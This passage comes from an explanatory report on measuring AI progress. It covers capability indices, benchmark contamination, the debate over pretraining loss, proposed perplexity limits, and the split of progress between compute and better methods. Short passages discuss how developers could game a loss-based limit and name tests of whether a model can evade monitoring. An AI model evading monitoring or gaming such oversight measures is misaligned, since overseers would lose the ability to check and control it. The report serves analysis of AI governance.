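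In practice, the scores are known, and software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models share benchmarks with each of them. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so the roughly straight upward trend it produces was not built in.

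The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the published index, so one unit corresponds to about 24 index points. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points. To interpret these scores in practical terms, Ho and colleagues compared them with time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate. The two measures agreed well (R² = 0.85), and a gain of 0.55 units corresponded to tasks about 7.6 times as long.

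Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average.

This is good evidence that test scores rise together, but weaker evidence that a single general ability explains the rise. Developers work on coding, mathematics and factual knowledge at the same time, so newer models would score higher than older ones on all three even if the skills had nothing in common. The index also covers only abilities that somebody has built a test for.

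### Contamination and training to the test

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data. The ECI formula counts a remembered answer the same as a reasoned one. Suppose leaked questions raise GPT-4.5's score on the invented benchmark from 50% to 70%. Based on that benchmark alone, its estimated capability would rise by ln(0.7/0.3)/4 ≈ 0.21 units, or 5 index points. If it had also taken nine other equally informative tests without leaks, the gain would shrink to about half a point, and the inflated score would stand out. But if the developer had prepared the model equally well for all ten tests, the index would rise by the full 5 points and no score would stand out.

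The problem also has milder forms. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models tended to do better on test items whose vocabulary is common in training text. Mistakes in a test's answer key offer a crude check for outright copying, since a model that scored well above 93% on MMLU would probably have learned them.

Developers can also inflate scores without any leak, by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 to start his own company, described this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compared models to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at them, but may have a worse career than someone who did well after 100 hours of practice. Sutskever thought this helped explain why models were having less economic effect than their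 test scores suggested.

### The sceptics and the results since 2025

For a March 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sutskever had similar doubts, mainly because he thought models generalise much worse than people do. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform them. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers.

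Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by seeing and acting, so a system trained mainly on text will lack a working model of the physical world. He has also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent 1% chance of taking the answer off course, a 500-token answer stays on course only 0.7% of the time.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the inference from scaling laws to general intelligence in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024). They argue that scaling laws predict loss, whereas users care about abilities, and no comparable law predicts which abilities will appear. In their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they add that a capable model changes the economy only as fast as organisations learn to rely on it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses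 in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, and that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data.

The Remote Labor Index tests some of these doubts better than exam questions can. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

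This is strong evidence against the view that models with high test scores have little practical ability. It also undermines LeCun's error argument, because such projects take far more than 500 tokens. Errors evidently aren't independent, and a model that checks its work can correct them. The evidence doesn't address LeCun's point about the physical world, since freelancers deliver all of this work by computer. It only partly answers Sutskever's complaint about generalisation, because developers can train on similar projects now that the index is well known, and the best model still falls short on 59% of the index's projects.

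In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone except company leaders had underestimated progress. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

None of this shows that compute was the cause, because developers also changed their training methods, data and the software around their models over the same period. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had assumed far more. Predictions in 2025 that AI would soon level off were wrong, but people who said, as Sutskever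 did, that progress would require new research could cite the same results as support. The AAAI respondents had answered a question about scaling up approaches they already knew, not about developing new ones.

### Extrapolating a trend that can change

Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend by three years and forecast a score of about 4.4 units in October 2028. That corresponds to tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it does not account for what drives the trend.

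In January 2025, Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pre-training "may be hitting a wall". That May, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* judged that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, the largest known pre-training runs, did not seem much better than models that had used far less compute. It added that GPT-4.5 had probably received rather ineffective reinforcement learning.

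In November 2026, OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out material from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz points out that after almost three years, GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than GPT-4's, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning. The slowdown that some people saw in pretraining was real but temporary.

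Estimates of when the next advance will arrive depend heavily on which of the two slopes one extends. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that the company expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent pace and almost three years at the earlier one.

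The change of slope may be partly an artefact, as Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models also train on more code, the kind of text OpenAI tested them on. Even if the acceleration is real, the chart plots loss against dates rather than training compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from bigger runs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as proof that pre-training still works but would like to see the same data plotted against training FLOP.

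### Perplexity as a basis for limits

Pachocki published these figures to support his proposal that developers agree on limits and promise not to cross each one until they understand their models well enough and can monitor what the models do. The main measure would be perplexity, the exponential of loss. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of 2.7, meaning the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of 2.1.

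On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea of limiting how much smarter than people AI can get, and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

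Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but objects to using loss alone as a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan uses, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

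| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly its minimum capability, but not its maximum. The same figures weaken the simplest form of the scaling hypothesis, because capability rose 22 points with almost no change in loss.

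Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat, because changes to training can worsen the measured loss without making the model weaker. Ivanov's extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

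The third concerns safety. If a limit covered only pre-training, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Ivanov estimated how much progress would still occur under a perplexity limit. The analysis covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its pre-trained base model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A limit would therefore have removed at most about half the progress, with a 95% interval from a quarter to about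 two-thirds. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which suggests that OpenAI's choice of code matters less than critics feared. However, these developers were free to improve pre-training. Under a limit, they would concentrate on everything else, so progress at a fixed loss might well speed up.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score such as the ECI would capture the gains from reinforcement learning. It would also reverse the usual incentive, because a developer close to the limit would want its model to score badly. Kaplan also proposes placing outside auditors at the companies to verify the measurements.

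## How much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods

Researchers measure better methods in units of compute because a model's test score does not show whether its developer reached it with a larger training run or with better methods. If an older method needs eight times as much compute as a new one to get the same result, the new method is worth a factor of eight. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this factor, so a developer who adopts the new method and also uses ten times as much physical compute has 80 times as much effective compute. Because the factors multiply, researchers usually compare their logarithms. By that measure, compute accounts for 53% of the increase in this example and the method for 47%.

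"Better methods" covers network design and training settings. Many estimates also include better training data, because they count anything that improves results without adding compute.

### A first estimate from past models

The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of news text. They then took the Chinchilla formula for loss and let weights and tokens become more effective each year:

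L = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and the rates a and b measure how fast methods improve. The effect of scale can be estimated by comparing models of different sizes from the same year, and the effect of methods by comparing models of the same size from different years. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold gain in compute efficiency each year.

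Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that gains from better methods compound to a factor of about 22,000 over the whole period. Physical compute grew about ten-million-fold, so on a logarithmic scale it contributed about 62% of the growth in effective compute.

The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers' methods differ, and that developers decide how much to scale up after seeing how well their methods work. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the benefit of those methods to scale. The fit overstates the benefit of methods if good methods let a developer lead with less data. In Whitfill's simulations, where methods improved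 by 45% a year, the fit estimated 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less (a correlation of −0.5).

The 2024 estimate may be too high, because controlled experiments put the exponent β at about 0.37, while the fit to past models found about 0.04. A fit that understates the value of extra text overstates the contribution of better methods. As a first pass, Whitfill would divide the rate of improvement by nine. Applied to the whole estimate, that would reduce 2.8-fold a year to about 12% a year. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, so the correction mainly shows how fragile the estimate is.

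### What raised scores from 2022 to 2025

The newer *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses test scores instead of loss. It analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores, corrected for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

Since scores cannot pass 100%, they converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1 and 88% has 2. They then fitted this equation:

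log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term has one value for each of three roughly equal stretches of time and represents methods the whole field shares. The developer term has one value for each of ten major companies and three groups of smaller developers, and represents private techniques, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model.

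Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to take a model from 50% to 69%. Moving from the first period to the last adds 0.69, the same gain as using about 7.5 times the compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). Shared methods therefore became about 7.5 times as efficient between those periods.

The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 30.2%, and the best of the last was GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. That is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute, and the two main contributions are:

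compute: 0.79 × log₁₀(5,000) = 0.79 × 3.7 ≈ 2.9

shared methods: 0.79 × log₁₀(7.5) = 0.79 × 0.875 ≈ 0.7

OpenAI's advantage over Meta adds another 0.3. Together, these contributions exceed the actual rise, leaving a remainder of −1.3. GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. By their calculation, compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and factors specific to each model explain 47%.

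The two figures describe different comparisons. How much compute explains depends on how widely it varies among the models compared, just as age explains little of the difference in height between pupils in one class but most of the difference between a five-year-old and a fifteen-year-old. The frontier comparison is between models 5,000-fold apart in compute, whereas many of the 809 models share a base model with others in the set. The leaderboard that supplied most of the data has 770 models built on only 211 base models. Two versions of the same base model have nearly the same training compute, so compute can't explain why one scores higher.

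Compute efficiency varies widely among models behind the frontier. Within a single company, and after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

### How well the shares hold up

The frontier result depends heavily on the figure of 0.79. When Mertens and colleagues also fitted their equation to 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47. The table compares Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 using each set of coefficients.

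| Source of the rise in log-odds | Coefficients from all 809 models | Coefficients from 61 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 times the compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| OpenAI's advantage over Meta | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| The particular models | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total, before rounding | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute remains the largest item in the second column but no longer accounts for the whole rise. Shared methods are now equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one, because each tenfold increase in compute adds less. The large negative remainder in the first column may have the same cause, because a slope fitted mostly to small models predicts a larger gain from GPT-4.5's compute than GPT-4.5 achieved.

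OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute GPT-4.5 used, and the figure comes from a third-party website. If the true amount were a tenth as large, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any models whose compute figures came from that site. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. In this rerun, compute adds 1.5 and shared methods add 0.7, while the actual rise was about 1.8. The numbers in the paper's table for the rerun do not add up, so the ranking of the two factors is more reliable than their exact sizes.

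The estimate for shared methods is also odd because it implies that they improved almost eightfold by the second period, which began in October 2023, and not at all after that. Three periods are probably too few to show when the methods improved. On a second benchmark, the competition problems of MATH Level 5, the estimated gain from shared methods was 11-fold, and compute's share at the frontier was 73 to 75%.

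Two other problems bias the estimates in opposite directions. The equation treats the quality of each company's methods as constant, so if OpenAI's private methods improved as its training runs grew, some of that improvement will look like an effect of compute. Distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, make methods look too good because the compute count leaves out the stronger model's training. Microsoft, for example, appears about 60 times as efficient as small developers, but its Phi models learned largely from text that larger models had written.

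The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because its data don't cover the compute these models use while answering. When they are included, compute matters less at the frontier but is still the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, so they miss most of the period when developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

### A more even split from many benchmarks

To separate compute from methods, one can compare models that a developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. In their paper on the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues did this with three generations of Meta's Llama models. They assumed that capability follows a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

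capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Models within one generation share the same recipe, so the slope k measures the effect of compute alone. It averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, or about 9 points on the published index. With this slope applied to frontier models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

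By these numbers, compute and better methods each account for about half of the progress, a much more even split than in the MMLU-Pro regression. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which at this slope adds 0.27 units each year, and better methods add 0.30. Together they come close to the 0.55 units that the best models actually gained each year.

The split is uncertain because the three generations give different slopes. With the slope from Llama 2, methods account for about 45% of progress and efficiency improves 4-fold a year. With the slope from Llama 3.1, methods account for about two-thirds and efficiency improves 20-fold a year. The full range of efficiency estimates runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The ECI data also include reasoning models, which probably explains part of the difference from the results of Mertens and colleagues.

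Some estimates are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, puts the gain at 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of capability, so it measures how quickly others can catch up more than how quickly the frontier moves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2- to 50-fold.

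If methods became ten times as efficient every year, they would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between the releases of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Yet the two models' designs are not very different. Epoch AI suggests two explanations: better data, and a few inventions whose value grows with compute.

### Inventions that are worth more at larger scale

Experiments can test the first explanation, because the researcher chooses both the method and the compute. Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested five kinds of component, including the optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) and the way the network encodes each token's position. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

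They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, which processes text one token at a time. At small scale, all the changes together, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements overlap, and both figures are far below 22,000.

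The gap between the designs widened as the models grew. After subtracting 1.9 for the loss that no model can avoid, Gundlach and colleagues found:

transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, and each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The curve for a transformer with 2017-style components had almost the same slope as the modern one's, so later refinements helped about as much at every size tested.

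Switching from OpenAI's 2020 scaling advice to DeepMind's also helps more in larger training runs, because following the earlier advice wastes little compute in a small run but a growing share as budgets rise.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the change in scaling advice 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from ten years of better methods might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law would give.

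The experiments used transformers with at most 29 million weights, and reaching 2023 compute budgets requires extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. A 25% change in the gap between the two exponents moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as about 36,000. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as they have tuned transformers. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is much stronger than the evidence about how large it becomes.

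If this is right, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer each year, increasing only the compute. This design activates only some of the weights for each token, which makes it about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. That gain is the same every year, so a comparison with an ordinary transformer shows no progress in methods, but the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases.

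Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the same point to explain the 8-month halving time. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), he attributes most of that rate to developers getting more out of the transformer as they scale it up, rather than to new inventions. A commenter replied that the 2024 data contain many models from after 2018, at various dates and sizes, so the fit should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. The reply is sound in principle, but date and compute rise together so closely in that data that the fit cannot separate their effects well.

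Other improvements do help at small scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025) trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights, and distinguished advances that need a lot of compute from those that don't. Three techniques, including a better way to encode each token's position, together made the smaller model 3.5 times as efficient. Two others, which limit or share parts of the calculation relating tokens to one another, made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one's efficiency about the same.

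Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models could keep improving even if the supply of compute stopped growing. But the same three changes made the larger model only 1.8 times as efficient, so their benefit halved when the model roughly doubled in size. Each run also stopped after 50,000 steps, long before training was complete, which may favour changes that mainly speed up early learning. The experiment shows that some improvements need little compute, but it doesn't show that they help as much in frontier models.

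### How much is really better data

Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that most of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better data. Developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and with synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Millidge adds that true algorithmic advances have begun to contribute more, especially in reinforcement learning. Data played a part there too, because reinforcement learning started to work once pre-trained models were good enough to earn some rewards.

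In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of newer data and newer training recipes. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

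The gains from better recipes and better data overlap. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold gain, but the newest recipe with the newest data was about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe with the oldest data, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They think the main value of better recipes may have been to keep very large runs stable, a benefit that an experiment with small models cannot detect.

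A public contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible holds the data constant. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach combines the contest's results with earlier ones and finds that methods alone improved efficiency about 1.6-fold a year. Gundlach attributes only a further 2- to 4-fold gain since 2019 to better text, if the amount of text stays the same. Much of the apparent gain from data may come from how developers use it. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, whereas later replications were trained on a larger collection once.

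Byrnes divides progress in methods into five kinds. The first is improvement to the core learning algorithm, which Byrnes credits with perhaps a 10-fold gain in efficiency since the transformer, not counting the change in scaling advice. The others are techniques for handling long texts, adjustments to particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that add abilities and are hard to express as efficiency. One commenter objected to the last category, arguing that such training does save compute because it can let a small model match a larger one trained without it.

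Gains from adjusting to new hardware are easy to count twice, once as better methods and once as more compute. If a company buys more chips and the share of their computing power it can use drops from 60% to 40%, engineers who restore it to 60% have made a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outside observer sees only that the company has more compute. Byrnes suspects that this double counting inflates the 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that better methods bring about a fourfold gain each year.

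As a check, Byrnes divides up the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 that Karpathy reported:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core algorithm) × 2.5 (adjustments to hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

These are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that the breakdown is possible. They still illustrate how much the question matters, because factors other than cheaper hardware account for about 72% of the fall in the cost of a fixed level of ability, measured on a logarithmic scale.

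### What "compute drives progress" can mean

The statement is largely right about the frontier up to March 2025 for models that do not reason at length. According to the MMLU-Pro regression, 5,000 times the compute with no change in methods would have raised Llama 2 70B's score from 30% to about 89%, while better shared methods with no extra compute would have raised it to about 46%. With the coefficients from larger models, the figures are 71% and 49%. The ECI estimates, which also cover reasoning models, support the weaker statement that compute supplied about half of the progress.

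People also use the phrase to mean that progress would stop without more compute, but these studies don't support that claim. In the ECI analysis, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, more than half the actual pace. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

A third meaning is that new methods bring gains only when developers have the compute to exploit them. The transformer is the best example, and it makes any division of credit between compute and methods partly arbitrary. Its advantage at small scale is clearly due to the invention itself. Its much larger advantage at 2023 compute budgets required both the invention and the compute, and removing either would have eliminated most of it. Ho and colleagues' 2024 formula assigns this joint gain to methods because the gain appears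 as rising efficiency over time. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it may owe more to growing compute budgets, and on their account a developer with little compute has gained far less from the same published ideas.

Compute could also drive progress indirectly, by allowing researchers to run the experiments that lead to better methods. All of these estimates count only the compute used to train the finished models, so they attribute gains from methods found through such experiments entirely to better methods.

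## What happens to progress if compute grows more slowly

Training compute is growing fivefold a year and chip sales only 2.5-fold, so the share of the world's new AI chips needed for the largest training runs doubles every year.

### Limits on supply

Leading developers' compute has grown faster than the chip supply partly because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference, and a smaller share a year earlier. A 12.5% share, the midpoint of that estimate, can double only three times before reaching 100%, and competition from other buyers would stop the growth well before that. A developer can also use more of its own chips for its main training run, but that leaves fewer for experiments and paying users.

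Once developers have used up these reserves, training compute can grow only as fast as the supply. A tenfold increase, which now takes 17 months, would then take two and a half years. If spending also stopped growing, so that only better chips added compute, it would take almost six years.

Spending is still rising, though at very different rates. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of at least 30%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

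A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, also takes about two years to build. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Edelman and Ho, 2025) predicted that such delays would slow the growth of compute. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Even so, the largest sites showed no slowdown by the middle of that year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

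Training also uses chips that could serve customers. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure relies on rough indicators such as Google's token counts. In November, Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. Inference also depends on memory and communication between chips, so slower growth in raw compute would not necessarily slow growth in the use of trained models by as much.

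### A forecast for slower growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Their model has two parts:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that their growth rates are proportional. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, a time horizon that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14 months.

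The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown moves the forecast date for AI that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. These dates may be too late because they assume the seven-month doubling time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites newer METR figures of four to seven months.

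The first equation has some support from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the logarithm of time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The second equation is an assumption that experiment compute alone determines how fast methods improve, so extra researchers, human or AI, cannot help. Whitfill and colleagues state this assumption and limit their forecast to a world where it holds.

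### Most research compute goes to experiments

Better methods could go on raising capability without larger training runs, but finding them takes compute too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
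| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Part of it paid for final training runs, and the rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' training FLOP, with assumptions about chip rental prices and how busy the chips were. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because a single video model accounts for about 40% of its training spending. Without its video models, the share spent on final runs falls to about 12%. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation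 than of the spending.

These figures suggest that OpenAI could have made its final runs about ten times larger, but only once, and only by giving up all other research, including the search for better methods.

Better methods may also need larger training runs to be useful, as the transformer did. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it further adds nothing. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation of the historical pattern, that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If growth stopped, researchers could look for methods that don't depend on it.

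### When researchers can replace compute

The answer depends on how easily research labour can stand in for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics, a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour by people and AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how readily a company swaps one input for the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per unit of labour. When σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra labour is useless without extra compute.

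Suppose compute (K) and research labour (L) both start at 1 with equal weights, and AI then multiplies research labour tenfold while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8. If σ is 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
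|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Any elasticity below one limits how much research effort can grow, but the limit can be high. At 0.8, research effort could still rise as much as 16-fold, enough for a long period of faster progress.

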